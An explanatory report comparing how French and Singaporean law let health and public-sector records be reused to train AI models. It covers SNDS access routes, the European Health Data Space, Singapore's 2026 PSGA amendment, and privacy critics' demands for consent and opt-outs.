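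The Public Health Code allows use of the SNDS for six broad purposes: informing the public about health and care, making and evaluating health policy, understanding health spending, informing professionals and hospitals about their own activity, monitoring threats to health, and supporting research, evaluation and innovation. A company training a model would rely on the last of these. The French data protection act separately requires the company's project to be in the public interest.

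The law forbids processing SNDS data for two purposes: promoting medicines, devices and other health products to doctors or hospitals, and excluding cover from insurance contracts or changing premiums. In French Business Law's translation, *Article L1461-1*, the insurance ban covers groups of people "presenting the same risk" as well as individuals. So a drug company can study the side effects of its product, but it can't use the data to find towns where doctors prescribe a rival product and send its sales staff there. An insurer can't charge diabetics more because the SNDS shows what their care costs.

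These bans apply to processing the data, and it is less certain that they cover published findings. If a university publishes a study showing that people with a certain illness cost twice the average, an insurer who reads it is probably not processing SNDS data. The bans might not stop the insurer from using that finding to set prices, though other French and European rules limit how insurers price health cover.

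### A worked example: choosing a route

A software company might want to predict, on the day a patient leaves hospital, whether that patient will be readmitted within thirty days, so that hospitals can telephone the people most at risk or arrange a nurse's visit. The SNDS suits this task well because it contains hospital records of readmissions and claims for the medicines and consultations that came before.

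Because the company would be reusing existing records, French law treats the project as research "not involving the human person". Such projects can take several routes, some of which don't require CNIL authorisation. For example, a project that meets every condition in one of the CNIL's numbered rulebooks, called reference methodologies, can go ahead on a declaration of compliance.

| Route | Who can use it, and for which data | Who has to approve the project |
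|---|---|---|
| MR-005 | Hospitals and their federations; hospital activity data only | Nobody in advance |
| MR-006 | Health companies, working through a research contractor; hospital activity data only | Nobody in advance |
| MR-008 | Organisations with a legitimate interest, except insurers, working through a research contractor; main SNDS database | The ethics and science committee |
| Sample of the SNDS | Anyone with a suitable project; up to two years' access | The Health Data Hub, within 15 days, after review by three outside experts |
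| Full procedure | Anyone with a suitable project; can include links to other databases | The CNIL, after the committee's opinion |

In 2024, 273 projects used the full procedure, 65 used MR-006, 18 used the sample and 17 used MR-005, according to Health Data Hub's *Procédure d'accès aux données de santé en France* (2025). Another 1,491 used MR-004, a rulebook for other medical records that generally excludes the SNDS. Most French health research therefore proceeds without individual CNIL authorisation, although the SNDS, the richest national database, is harder to access.

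The guide's example for MR-005 is a study of readmissions after a stroke. The CNIL acknowledges a declaration in about 48 hours, and a hospital could begin such a study soon afterwards if it worked on the platform of the agency that manages hospital data. The company could do something similar through MR-006, but it also wants to know what medicines patients collected after going home, which hospital data alone would not show.

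MR-008 covers the main SNDS database. Health Data Hub's *Reference Framework MR-008* (2026), an English version of the CNIL's July 2023 text, sets out the conditions. The company would need an expressly favourable opinion from the committee. It would never see individual records, because an independent contractor would do all the analysis. The data could cover the current year and the nine before it. Access would last as long as the study needed, up to five years, with a two-year extension possible in exceptional cases. The contractor could not match the SNDS with hospital files or reuse data from an earlier study.

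The project must also fit one of six kinds of study, none of which mentions training a model. The closest is the description and analysis of illnesses and patients' paths through care, which would cover a study of which patients return to hospital and why. Building a product to sell fits less clearly. A company that declares compliance without meeting the conditions is legally liable, but it could ask the Hub or the CNIL first. If the company also wants hospitals' blood test results in the model, it can't use MR-008 and has to go through the full procedure.

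### From application to data

*Le nouveau téléservice santé et recherche* (Cabanes and de Vivie, April 2026) explains the current procedure for the CNIL and the Hub. The company fills in a form on the CNIL's website, saves it as a PDF and sends it to the Hub with its supporting documents. These include a scientific protocol, public declarations of interest, the notice for patients, a diagram of how the data will move and, where the project needs one, a privacy risk assessment.

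The form asks for a legal basis under the GDPR. For a private company, this would usually be its legitimate interest. Research meets the additional Article 9 condition for health data if it follows a reference methodology or obtains the CNIL's authorisation. If the project departs from a methodology, the company has to identify and justify each difference.

The company may also use only the data its project needs, so it must explain why it wants each category of information and how many years of history. This conflicts with a common practice in machine learning, where developers often put in every available variable and use the algorithm to find the useful ones. To include a patient's commune, for example, the company has to argue in advance that it matters for readmission. It could reasonably cite distance from a hospital, poverty or a shortage of doctors.

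The Hub checks that the file is complete and passes it to the Ethics and Scientific Committee for Health Research, Studies and Evaluations (CESREES). The committee has about twenty members, appointed by government decree, and can call on outside experts. It has a month to give an opinion on the project's aims, methods, ethics and scientific quality, on whether the project needs personal data and, where relevant, on the public interest.

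Whether a readmission model serves the public interest would depend on its use. A hospital could use the predictions to look after vulnerable patients, or to avoid admitting those who are likely to be expensive. Patients' representatives on such committees see it as their job to raise this kind of issue. One told France Assos Santé that when the experts' debates become lofty, the representatives bring them back to how a project will help patients.

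Under the full procedure, the committee's opinion doesn't bind the company, which can revise its application or submit it unchanged, though Cabanes and de Vivie strongly recommend revising. Under MR-008, the simplified route, the project cannot start without a favourable opinion, and no CNIL decision follows. The committee therefore has more power under MR-008 than under the full procedure.

Once the company confirms the final version, the Hub sends it to the CNIL, which has two months to decide and can extend that to four. If the CNIL does not decide in time, French law treats the request as approved, provided the committee's opinion was expressly favourable. France Assos Santé reports that between 2023 and 2024 the CNIL cut its average time by a week and handled a third of requests in under a month.

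The CNAM then prepares the data, which takes much longer. The federation cites a 2023 report by the government's social affairs inspectorate, which estimated that preparation and extraction took ten to twelve months on average. The CNAM has since tripled the staff who do this work, and the wait has fallen. At the 2023 pace, the company would have waited 13 to 17 months after filing a complete application, including three to five months for reviews. This excludes the time spent writing the protocol and filling in forms, which the official limits do not cover.

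Linking the SNDS with hospital records takes even longer. The *Guide de référence pour l'appariement EDS-SNDS* (2025), published by the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP), warns applicants to plan for delays and lists five institutions they have to deal with. If the two files share no identifier, analysts can match them on common details such as birth month and dates of stay, but they may combine the records of two different people. Exact matching uses social security numbers, and the CNIL recommends special arrangements for these, including having third parties handle them.

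The company must also inform the public. The GDPR normally requires a notice to each person, but the CNIL accepts a public notice for studies that use only the main SNDS database. MR-008 requires the company to post this notice on its website and list the project in the Hub's public directory. The notice must explain people's rights, including the right to object.

### Inside the workspace

Analysts work on the data in what the rules call a controlled environment, a computer system that meets the SNDS security standard, rather than on the company's own computers. Under MR-008, the CNIL must have examined that environment within the past three years, as part of a project it authorised. Each user signs an undertaking and has a duty of professional secrecy. The data must stay in the European Union, and nobody can consult it from elsewhere, with narrow exceptions for one-off access.

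One provider, the CASD, runs secure remote servers for researchers. According to its *Guide Utilisateur*, new users first attend an enrolment session, where staff demonstrate how to connect and explain the security rules and the procedures for importing and exporting files.

MR-008 allows only anonymous results to be exported. It is easy to check that a table of readmission rates by age band and illness is anonymous, but harder to check a trained model, because some models retain details of the records they were trained on. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge case by case.

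A decision tree can reveal information about individual patients. It sorts patients into smaller and smaller groups and attaches a prediction to each. A group of women born in March 1987, living in a particular village and admitted for a particular rare illness may contain only one person. Anyone who has the model and knows her can then read off whether she went back to hospital. The developer can prevent this by requiring every group to contain at least, say, a hundred patients. A simple statistical formula with forty coefficients, calculated from millions of hospital stays, would reveal almost nothing about any one patient. A large neural network would need proper testing before anyone could call it anonymous.

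When the study ends, the company sends its methods and results to the Hub for publication. MR-008 forbids archiving the data, so the company could not go back to the original records years later to find out why its model had begun to make mistakes. Changes to the project may also need new permission. Plateforme des données de santé's *Guide pédagogique sur les modifications substantielles* (2026) gives a change in the study population as an example of how long-running projects evolve. A company that plans to retrain its model every year would do well to say so in its first application.

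To reduce repetition, the CNIL can issue a single decision covering a series of similar studies. It has also approved Prométhée, a permanent warehouse of SNDS data that the CASD hosts. According to CASD's *Authorization of the ‘Prométhée’ SNDS health data warehouse*, the warehouse is meant to remove the need for one-off requests in complex studies that follow patients over time. Hospitals, researchers and companies could use it.

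### What the European Health Data Space will change

Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which created the European Health Data Space, entered into force on 26 March 2025. Its rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, and from March 2031 for some categories such as genetic and clinical trial data. Each member state must designate at least one health data access body, which will receive applications, issue permits and provide the data in a secure environment. Someone who needs only statistics can ask for an anonymised answer instead of a permit.

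The regulation's permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices and AI systems. The readmission company would no longer have to present its product as a study of patients' paths through care. It could also apply for data from several countries at once.

| | France in 2026 | Under the regulation, from March 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The CNIL after the CESREES's opinion, or the CESREES alone under MR-008 | A health data access body |
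| Time to decide | One month for the CESREES, then two to four for the CNIL | Three months, which the body can extend to six |
| Time to deliver the data | Ten to twelve months on average in the 2023 estimate | Three to six months for the holder, then normally two for the access body |
| Forbidden uses | Promoting health products to professionals; excluding insurance cover or changing premiums | These, and also harmful decisions about jobs or loans, and advertising in general |

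With no extensions, the company would have its data eight months after a complete application, about half the French total at the 2023 pace. But the regulation alone can't speed up the CNAM, which would need enough staff and computing capacity to deliver in three to six months what took it most of a year in 2023. The Hub could shorten this step by hosting the whole main SNDS database itself, but that has had to wait for its move off Microsoft's cloud.

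The regulation also requires private clinics, companies and research groups to share data, subject to protections for trade secrets and intellectual property. France Assos Santé fears that disease registers and studies of volunteers will lose participants if people see their data go to projects of doubtful value. People will have a right to opt out, though that may not reassure a volunteer who wants to help cancer research but not a food company.

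### The state of French reform

France has to adapt its law to the regulation, which leaves much of the organisation to member states. The main dispute is about who should judge the public interest. In its May 2026 paper, the patients' federation asked France to keep an independent committee and an independent authority. Others want fewer prior authorisations, as the Aghion and Bouverot commission did in 2024.

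The federation's best argument is that the reviews took much less time than extraction. It also points out that France has already replaced its review committee twice, in 2017 and 2020, and that applicants had to learn new rules each time. It bases its case against trusting data users on research about conflicts of interest. Studies with food industry support were five times more likely to find no link between sugary drinks and obesity, and papers with industry funding or a conflict of interest were 21 times more likely to report results unfavourable to the Nutri-Score food label.

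Those figures support scrutiny of companies' research, but they don't show that a committee reading protocols in advance would catch the bias. The committee might catch a badly chosen comparison, but it would not catch a company that ran an honest study and then withheld the result. A rule on publishing results, which MR-008 already has, is better suited to that problem.

As part of the more technical preparations, the Hub has put online a catalogue describing the available databases in a European format. It also works with a group of French institutions that has 4.6 million euros in EU funding to make French data easier to find and reuse. A national digital health council has overseen the preparations since the start of 2026. In September one of its working groups published a first note on what holders should charge for supplying data. Magrez (2026), in *Le Conseil du numérique en santé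 publie ses premiers travaux*, reported that the note proposed a method of calculation and left several points unsettled. A fee that reflects the full cost of extraction could keep out a start-up that had met every other requirement.

The CNIL is also revising its rulebooks. In May 2026 it updated MR-001 and MR-003 (ANRS, *Updated CNIL reference methodologies*, 2026), but these cover research with human participants, so they don't help the readmission company. A separate working group, which finished in early 2026, tried to define when researchers may skip individual notices, and the next rulebooks should draw on its conclusions.

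### The European proposals on the GDPR and data reuse

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 could affect French health data. It proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which member states have since refused. MR-008 treats all SNDS records as personal data, but under the Commission's definition a company might have argued that the records were not personal data when it held them.

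As Snitem (2026), the medical device industry's association, noted in a presentation that January, the proposal also contains two new exceptions to the ban on processing sensitive data, one for biometric identity checks and one for developing and operating AI systems. The AI exception mainly helps developers whose training data happens to include sensitive details. They would have to try to avoid collecting such details and remove any they found, so the exception would not help the readmission company, which needs health records. Article 9(4) of the GDPR also lets member states set further conditions for health data, so France could keep its permits even if Article 9's list of exceptions changes.

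The Omnibus would merge the EU's rules on reusing public-sector information into a single law, the Data Act. Public bodies could then set special conditions and higher charges for very large companies, which would partly address Cytermann's worry about the internet giants. France would still have to decide to use this power and make an exception to its principle that public data is free for everyone.

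## How Singapore's law lets agencies share data with each other and with outside partners

Under Singapore's PSGA, public agencies share records with each other at a minister's direction. An amendment that Parliament passed in January 2026 would also let a minister approve sending records to a charity or company. The PSGA has no equivalent of France's procedure for reusing health records, which starts with an application from whoever wants the data.

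Only three of the 112 clauses in Parliament of Singapore's *Public Sector (Governance) Bill* (2017), which became the Act, deal specifically with data sharing. The Bill is largely about how statutory boards appoint their chief executives, handle conflicts of interest and present their accounts. The data-sharing clauses rely on a general power in section 4, which lets ministers tell agencies to follow government policy.

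### Directions and the seven purposes

A direction under section 4 can go to every public agency or only to some. It requires them to follow a government policy on a subject such as staffing, finance, information technology or data. When it concerns sharing information, or re-identifying people in anonymised information, the Act calls it a data sharing direction. A minister can give a direction only for one or more of seven purposes:

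- upholding the values of the public sector
- saving money or making the public sector more efficient
- improving the policies, programmes and services that agencies plan and deliver
- keeping the government working through disruptions
- looking after public money and resources responsibly
- managing risks to the government's finances
- helping agencies to work together as one government

Almost any official reason for sharing data would fit at least one of these purposes. The list excludes private profit and an official's personal curiosity, but it excludes no type of record and gives little guidance on how strong the reason must be. Improving services is the broadest purpose and the one that mentions data analytics.

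The Act defines its terms broadly. Information means any data that a person or a computer can process, so a direction can cover traffic counts and business licences as well as welfare files. An agency controls information that someone else stores for it, so a ministry's files remain under the Act when they are stored on a contractor's server. The public sector includes ministries, organs of state and many statutory boards, including the bodies that regulate doctors and architects. It does not include town councils, which manage public housing estates.

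A direction can take the form of a circular. It has no legislative effect, so Parliament doesn't vote on it, but agencies must comply. Under section 11, a direction can't contradict the Act or any other written law, and it doesn't bind an agency where it would interfere with a quasi-judicial decision or a function that the law makes independent. A minister also can't use a direction to require a particular act or result concerning a particular person. A minister could therefore direct agencies to share the records of all children in certain circumstances, but apparently couldn't use a direction to demand one child's file.

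SAFER, a unit at the Ministry of Social and Family Development (MSF), depends on such sharing. It combines data from the police, the Central Narcotics Bureau and other agencies to detect possible child abuse (Tan, 2026, *New MSF unit analyses data from police, CNB and other agencies*). The ministry set it up as part of its response to the death of a child, Megan Khung. A drug arrest and a noise complaint to the police may each look minor to the agency that recorded them, but the ministry would want to see both if they concerned the same home. Finding such a family earlier would improve services.

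### What a direction can override

An official who learns something in confidence usually has a judge-made common law duty to keep it confidential. The duty doesn't prevent disclosure if the person consents or the public interest justifies it, but an official can't always be sure that a court would agree. Section 6 removes this uncertainty when a direction covers sharing between agencies. The agency and its officers may then share the information as far as the direction permits, despite any common law duty of confidentiality.

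Section 6 leaves two other kinds of confidentiality in place: legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and their clients, and contractual confidentiality. If a bank gives an agency payments data under an agreement that forbids passing it on, a direction doesn't release the agency from that agreement. This matters for Singapore's AI plans in finance and transport because companies can insist on such terms before they share data.

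Many statutory boards have founding Acts that forbid their staff to disclose the board's information, and a direction can't contradict a written law. The 2018 legislation therefore rewrote those secrecy rules. According to OpenGov Asia, a news site on government technology, the standard secrecy provision now allows disclosure permitted by law, including under the PSGA.

The list of amended statutes includes the Act that established the tax authority, but not the Income Tax Act, which has its own secrecy rule. So a direction alone probably can't give an agency access to tax returns, and the agency would have to find an exception in the tax law. The government can share data for seven purposes, but separate secrecy rules protect some of the most sensitive records.

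### Offences by officials and contractors

The Act sets out three offences. Each carries a fine of up to 5,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both.

| Offence | Who can commit it | What the prosecution must prove | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised disclosure | Agency officers, board members and chief executives | The person disclosed information outside the direction, knowing this or being reckless about it | Another law or a court order permitted or required the disclosure |
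| Use for gain | The same people, and contractors and their employees | The person used the agency's information and gained from it personally | The information was generally available |
| Re-identification | Agency officers, board members and chief executives | The person acted to identify someone in anonymised information without authority, knowing this or being reckless about it | The identity was public, or another law or a court order permitted or required the act |

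Defendants have to prove these defences on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the defence is more likely true than not. Gain covers money, property, services and the chance of better pay, so an engineer who used a ministry's files to win a promotion could be guilty. The wording "takes any action to re-identify" suggests that attempting re-identification is enough to commit that offence.

An official who looks up a neighbour's benefit record, tells nobody and gains nothing commits none of the three offences. Internal discipline or another law would have to deal with that. The penalties apply to people who knew they were breaking the rules, didn't care whether they were, or profited, so they don't cover most careless handling of data.

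### What Parliament changed in January 2026

The 2018 Act authorised sharing only within the public sector. When Parliament debated the Act, some members asked about charities, and the government promised to return to the question. The government held a public consultation from 12 August to 2 September 2025 and introduced a bill on 5 November. Parliament passed the bill on 12 January 2026.

Until the amendment takes effect, an agency that wants to send personal data to a charity generally needs each person's consent, a specific law, or a public interest argument under the common law. In The Star's *Proposed law changes in Singapore will cut red tape in data sharing* (2026), Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, said that an agency relying on public interest would probably have to satisfy itself that the sharing serves a legitimate public purpose, that the data is necessary,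 and that nothing else would achieve the same result. A new pilot programme may need a fresh assessment. Officials are cautious because they risk prosecution if they get it wrong.

The amendment replaces the data sharing direction with a "data sharing and use direction". According to *Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill Introduced to Allow Sharing of Information* (2025), a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, such a direction can authorise an agency to use its own information, re-identify anonymised information, or share information with another agency or someone outside the public sector. The direction must specify the purposes, the information and the parties. Lau, who took the bill through Parliament, said officials might, for example, need to re-identify people to repair corrupted or destroyed datasets.

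Sharing outside the public sector also needs a "further authorisation" by a minister or a delegate. The authorisation must state the specific purpose, which of the seven statutory purposes it falls under, the data and the partner. According to The Star, it must also list the parties the partner engages, so a charity's software supplier would have to be named. In *Closing Speech By MOS Jasmin Lau, For Second Reading*, Lau (2026) said that ministers would delegate only to the senior leadership of the public service and that any delegation would be public.

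The partner must then accept contractual terms of use, which will require up-to-date anti-malware software, regular checks for vulnerabilities, a fixed retention period, deletion of the data when that period ends, and a yearly declaration of compliance. The agency or a qualified third party will audit partners more often if they hold more sensitive data, and partners with the most sensitive data will have to review their privileged accounts every month. The government refused to set lighter rules for small charities because they can hold data as sensitive as a large charity's, but it promised to help them meet the standard.

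The terms of use seem to have a weaker legal footing than the purpose test and the authorisation, although the government presents all three as equal safeguards and gov.sg's *What is the Public Sector (Governance) Act (PSGA) (Amendment) Bill?* (2026) calls them all mandatory. In her opening speech, Lau attributed the purpose test and the authorisation to clause 3 of the bill but cited no clause for the terms of use. *Singapore to expand public sector data sharing law*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the bill doesn't prescribe a data governance framework for partners. The terms therefore appear to depend on contracts and the government's internal rules, which ministers can tighten or loosen without returning to Parliament.

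The test for outside sharing is also easier to meet than the old public interest argument. A minister has to identify a purpose, but the published conditions leave out Lee's other two steps, which ask whether the data is necessary and whether something else would do. He Ting Ru (2026), in *Speech by He Ting Ru on the Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill*, asked whether ministers would have to weigh sensitivity, proportionality and less intrusive alternatives. In reply, Lau mainly discussed the purpose, scope, recipients and the partner's ability to protect the data. Officials may well consider necessity anyway, because internal rules limit access to people who need the data.

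The amendment also extends criminal liability to individuals at outside partners. The PDPA already punishes people who knowingly misuse personal data held by an organisation or agency, and the amendment adjusts those offences to cover shared data. For data that isn't personal, it adds new offences to the PSGA. Yuen Law's *Can Singapore Help More People in Need Without Sacrificing Data Privacy?* identifies one as section 7(1A), which makes unauthorised disclosure a crime. For example, a trade association might receive figures on small companies to tailor a support scheme. An employee who passed them to a competitor could go to prison, even though the figures describe no individual. The penalties match those for officials.

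Partners also keep their ordinary duties as organisations under the PDPA, and the regulator can fine them for breaches involving personal data. The same has applied to agencies' contractors for some years. Global Compliance News' *Singapore first phase of implementation of the Personal Data Protection Amendment Act* (2021) reported that organisations acting on an agency's behalf had lost their exemption from the PDPA's main provisions.

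A last change lets agencies use their own data for the seven purposes. They could already share data for those purposes, and Lau called it counter-intuitive that they were less sure about using it themselves, as the education ministry had been with its survey of parents. This change got less attention than the sharing with charities, but it may matter more for AI because an agency won't need the further authorisation or a contract to analyse its own records.

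### Whether the amendment is in force

After the bill passed, the new rules could take effect only once the president had assented and the government had set a starting date by notice in the official gazette. Hogan Lovells expected a commencement order to bring the provisions in all at once or in phases, with regulations and guidelines to follow. The government had planned for the new rules to start in the second half of 2026.

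By early December 2026, there was no apparent public notice that the amendment had taken effect. It may have done so unnoticed, but it is safer to treat it as passed by Parliament and not yet in force. Until it takes effect, charities have to rely on consent, the public interest or a specific law.

### The disability charities, step by step

The government's main example was the one in which charities visiting disabled people had received only their addresses. MSF wanted SG Enable, the disability agency, and the charities to help these people find work, training and other services. The address list revealed a sensitive fact, that a disabled person lived in each household, but left out the details that would have made a visit useful.

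| Step | Before the amendment | Once it is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a legal basis | Several teams at the ministry debate whether the common law public interest applies | The ministry relies on the purpose of improving services |
| Approving the sharing | Officials judge how much they can safely release | A minister or senior delegate signs a document naming SG Enable, each charity, the data and the purpose |
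| Choosing the data | Addresses only | Whatever the document lists, such as type of disability, needs and age |
| Binding the charity | A contract and the PDPA | A contract on more consistent terms, the PDPA, and offences that clearly cover staff who misuse the shared data |
| Visiting the family | The family explains everything from the beginning | The visitor already knows the main facts |

The amendment's largest change is to who carries the legal risk. An official who shared too much under the common law route might have to defend the decision in court, whereas under the amendment the official can point to a signed authorisation. This should make ministries more willing to share data, and it addresses the cause of the problem, since MSF already had the data and wanted to share it.

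The ministry doesn't need the person's consent at any stage. The PDPA allows a private organisation to receive and use personal data without consent where another written law authorises this, so the charity doesn't need it either. Lau defended this by arguing that a charity can't ask permission from people it hasn't found yet, and that some of those who most need help don't answer letters. Critics accept the aim but want people to be able to find out who holds their data. Tiong (2026) asked for a public register in *Speech by Kenneth Tiong on the Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill*.

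The law would permit the ministry to share more but not require it to. A cautious official could still authorise too little, or a careless one too much. A visitor helping with transport needs to know that someone uses a wheelchair, but not their diagnosis or psychiatric history, and officials could draft the document to separate the two. How well the new system works will depend on whether they do this for each charity or attach the whole file.

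### Training a model on shared records

Neither the 2018 Act nor the published summaries of the amendment contain special rules for AI, but the Act does mention analytics. One of the seven purposes for sharing data is to improve policies and services "whether by carrying out data analytics work or otherwise". Because analytics is only a means to that purpose, an agency can't justify sharing data just by saying that somebody wants to build a model. The model has to improve something that public agencies plan or deliver.

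In a hypothetical case, one of the disability charities notices that some of its clients move into residential care in a crisis, often after the elderly parent who looked after them falls ill. The charity wants a model that predicts which households are likely to reach that point within a year, so that staff can visit sooner. A software company would build the model from MSF's records.

If the charity makes these visits as part of a ministry programme, sharing the data with it easily passes the purpose test. Sharing would fail the test if the charity meant to use the predictions to choose whom to ask for donations. The company's position is harder to settle because Lau said that agencies would never share data with partners for their commercial benefit, yet the company will charge a fee and may want to sell a version of the finished model to private care homes. The fee is surely acceptable,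 since agencies routinely pay contractors, but selling the model looks like the commercial benefit that Lau ruled out. Her words are not part of the Act, although Singapore's courts can consult ministers' speeches when they interpret a statute. The ministry would do better to forbid the sale in the contract.

The charity's existing authorisation would cover home visits but not training a model, which is a different use. Visitors need current details of current clients, while a model needs several years of history, including records of the many households that never had a crisis, because it learns by comparing them with those that did. Most of those people would never have been the charity's clients, so the minister or delegate would have to approve a much larger release, with the software company listed as a recipient.

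The next condition concerns the form of the data. Lau said that partners would get anonymised data where they don't need to identify anyone. The company could train the model on coded records, without names. Under Singapore's official terminology these may count as anonymised, although a row showing a rare condition, an age and a neighbourhood could still identify one person. Staff would need names once the model is in use, so that they know which households to visit. It would be sensible for the ministry to give the company coded past records, run the finished model on its own current files, and send the charity a short list of households to visit. The published conditions don't require this, and the ministry could also send the charity everything in a single file if the authorisation allowed it.

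When the retention period ends, the company must delete the records. It is unclear whether it must also delete the model, which may retain details of those records. The PSGA's definition of information is probably wide enough to include a model's parameters, but the Act's rules apply to information under an agency's control, and a model that a company trained on its own computers may not qualify. The contract could again settle the matter by requiring the company to hand over the model or test it for traces of individual records.

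If an engineer used the records to train an extra model without permission, the company would breach its contract and perhaps the PDPA. It is less clear whether the engineer would have committed a crime, because the PDPA's offence of improper use requires a resulting gain, harm or loss. An experiment that caused none of these might fall outside that offence.

Several questions that matter to the families have no answer in the statute:

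- how accurate the model must be before anyone acts on it
- whether a person must review each prediction
- whether a household can learn that it has a score, or challenge it
- whether the ministry may later use the same scores to plan budgets or check claims

Ministers may answer some of these questions in guidelines. A French committee would at least have asked about the scientific method before the project began. The Singapore procedure focuses on purpose, recipient and security, so a badly designed model could satisfy all three safeguards if a trusted recipient kept the data secure.

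The ministry could build the model itself much more easily. It could use its own records under the own-use clause, add other agencies' data under a direction, and avoid the further authorisation. This gives agencies a reason to keep AI work in-house or with a state technical agency. The amendment also excludes some applicants whom the French system admits, because it covers only partners in the government's work. The French company with an idea about hospital readmissions could file its own application, but a start-up in Singapore would first need an agency that wanted its help. Otherwise, it would have to rely on open data, consent or whatever access the planned system for research data offers.

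### Health records under two laws

On 12 January 2026, Parliament also had before it a Health Information Bill, which Parliament of Singapore's *Order Paper Supplement* (2026) lists beside the PSGA amendment. The bill governs the National Electronic Health Record, a shared system that healthcare providers use to contribute and look up patients' information. Lau described the two bills as complementary. Which law applies depends on the use of the record rather than the type of agency.

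| Use of the national health record | Law that applies |
|---|---|
| A public agency's doctor sees a patient, or its laboratory runs a test | Health Information Bill |
| The Ministry of Home Affairs carries out a medical examination required by statute | Health Information Bill |
| The same ministry assesses whether a regular uniformed officer is fit to carry a weapon or take on a more demanding post | PSGA |
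| Another agency analyses de-identified records to make policy | PSGA |

Lau mentioned one exception, the assessments of officers in the home affairs ministry, which runs the police and the civil defence force, among other services. These assessments are not healthcare, and no statute requires them, so they fall outside the Health Information Bill. The ministry will use the PSGA to get the records, on grounds of public safety. Public safety is not among the seven purposes, so the direction would have to rely on a broader one, such as improving services or public-sector efficiency. The purposes are broad enough that this would not be difficult.

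The ministry must seek the officer's consent and carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people concerned. Both requirements come from the public service's own rules. Lau told Parliament that agencies would apply them to health information used for employment or insurance, although the statute doesn't require it. The home affairs ministry must consult the health ministry before waiving either requirement, which implies that it could waive them afterwards. Because an officer who refuses consent may lose the post, the assessment is probably the more useful protection.

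Training a medical model on the national record could fall under either the PSGA or the health law. Using a tool to help choose a patient's treatment is part of healthcare, but developing that tool from thousands of old records looks more like the analysis that Lau assigned to the PSGA. On that reading, a public agency could use de-identified records to develop the tool under the PSGA's broad purposes, and a hospital would then apply it to a patient's record under the stricter health law. If the agency hired a company to develop the tool, it would need the minister's further authorisation, and the terms of use would have to include security measures that match those in the Health Information Bill.

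## The privacy critics' case: consent, opting out and knowing who holds the data

Agencies in France and Singapore do not normally need people's consent to reuse their records. In Singapore a minister signs an authorisation, and in France a committee reads a protocol. The people whose records are being discussed have little part in either process. Privacy critics in both countries think the state owes these people more because they had no choice about handing over their records.

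### The argument from compulsion

Customers whose supermarket reuses their data chose to shop there and can go elsewhere. Claire Morel has no such choice about her health insurer, and to stay out of the SNDS she would have to give up reimbursement and avoid hospitals. The state collects her records so that the insurer can pay her bills. That reason doesn't extend to training a model on the same records ten years later, so the new use needs its own justification, and critics don't want the ministry or company that stands to gain from it to be the only judge. They ask to have a say in the reuse, to know who receives the data, and to share in whatever it produces.

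Defenders of data sharing can reply that taxes are compulsory too. Taxpayers cannot withhold the share that pays for a motorway they dislike, because Parliament decides such things for everyone. This is a good reply to the demand for an individual veto but a poor one to the demands for knowledge and benefit, since taxpayers can read published budgets and drive on the motorway. The comparison is also inexact because euros are interchangeable, whereas a record of a psychiatric admission can harm the person it describes, so there is more reason to let that person withhold it.

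In France, La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, has campaigned against the Health Data Hub, and doctors' unions joined a court challenge to it in 2020. The CNIL, the data protection regulator, questioned in a January 2019 opinion on the bill behind the Hub whether purpose limitation could hold while the state accumulated data to feed AI. France Assos Santé, the patients' federation, is less critical and supports wide sharing of health data, provided that it serves the public interest and respects patients' rights.

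In Singapore the main critics in Parliament belong to the Workers' Party, the largest opposition party. Tiong and He Ting Ru both accepted the aim of the January 2026 amendment, and neither asked for a general right of consent. He Ting Ru asked whether agencies had first tried to get consent from disabled people and their families, but otherwise the two MPs concentrated on openness and oversight. Legal academics in Singapore have criticised the exemption of public agencies from the PDPA.

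### What people in France can refuse

French policy presumes that patients agree to the use of their health data unless they object. According to France Assos Santé, the state presumes this because safeguards protect the data: security, public information about its use, and an independent check of the public interest.

Health Data Hub's *Mes droits* (2026), a leaflet for patients, says they can object to the use of their data in research. An objection stops anyone using or keeping the data, except in special cases that the leaflet doesn't list. Patients can also ask for a copy of their data and an account of how organisations have used it. They can ask a research team to erase the data, though the team can refuse if this would seriously compromise the study. An earlier version, Health Data Hub's *Mes droits* (2021), also mentioned uses to which patients could not object. These are probably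 the uses that public bodies make of the SNDS for their own official tasks.

Objecting takes some effort. The Hub advises patients to write to the data protection officer of each organisation concerned, whose details appear in notices from hospitals and research teams. A patient who missed the notice has to work out whom to ask. For the SNDS, the CNAM handles objections, while the research teams must inform people. The federation France Assos Santé complained in *Mission sur l'utilisation secondaire des données de santé* (2024) that this division causes confusion and even serves as a pretext for telling patients less. It wanted a single place to object, which the Hub was then helping to develop.

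The federation's most damaging point is that the great majority of patients never receive the notice, so they have no practical way to exercise their rights. If so, presumed agreement has a weak basis, because a patient's failure to object may indicate agreement only if the patient knew about the use.

The federation still doesn't want France to ask for consent every time. It fears that repeated requests would weary people, as cookie banners do, and it thinks patients don't yet know enough to choose by purpose, company or study. But it also rejects a single choice between sharing everything and sharing nothing, because many people's views lie in between. That seems to leave a separate choice for each database, which would be workable but crude.

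People in France who want to object to the use of their tax, school or welfare records mostly have to rely on Article 21 of the GDPR. It lets them object to processing for a public task on grounds relating to their own situation, and the agency must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The right doesn't apply when a law obliges the agency to process the data, and Parliament can restrict it further.

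The European Health Data Space will make it simpler to refuse the secondary use of health records. Under Article 71 of the regulation, people will be able to opt out at any time without giving reasons, and reverse the decision later. Opting out won't stop data users who already have a permit. A member state may also let public bodies, but not companies, use the records of people who have opted out, for purposes such as public health, official statistics or important research in the public interest, if they can't get equivalent data in time by other means.

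### Singapore's objection: incomplete data

Yip Hon Weng, an MP from Singapore's governing party, asked whether people could opt out of data sharing with outside partners. Lau (2026) replied in *Closing Speech By MOS Jasmin Lau* that this was "not feasible". She argued that if some people opted out, agencies and their partners would have incomplete data and might provide too little for groups with specific needs they didn't know about.

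Part of this argument doesn't apply to Yip's question, which was about partners. A disabled man who kept his file from a charity would still be in the ministry's own records. The ministry could count him when deciding how many day centres to fund, and it could give the charity the totals. The charity's visiting list would leave out only people who had chosen not to be on it.

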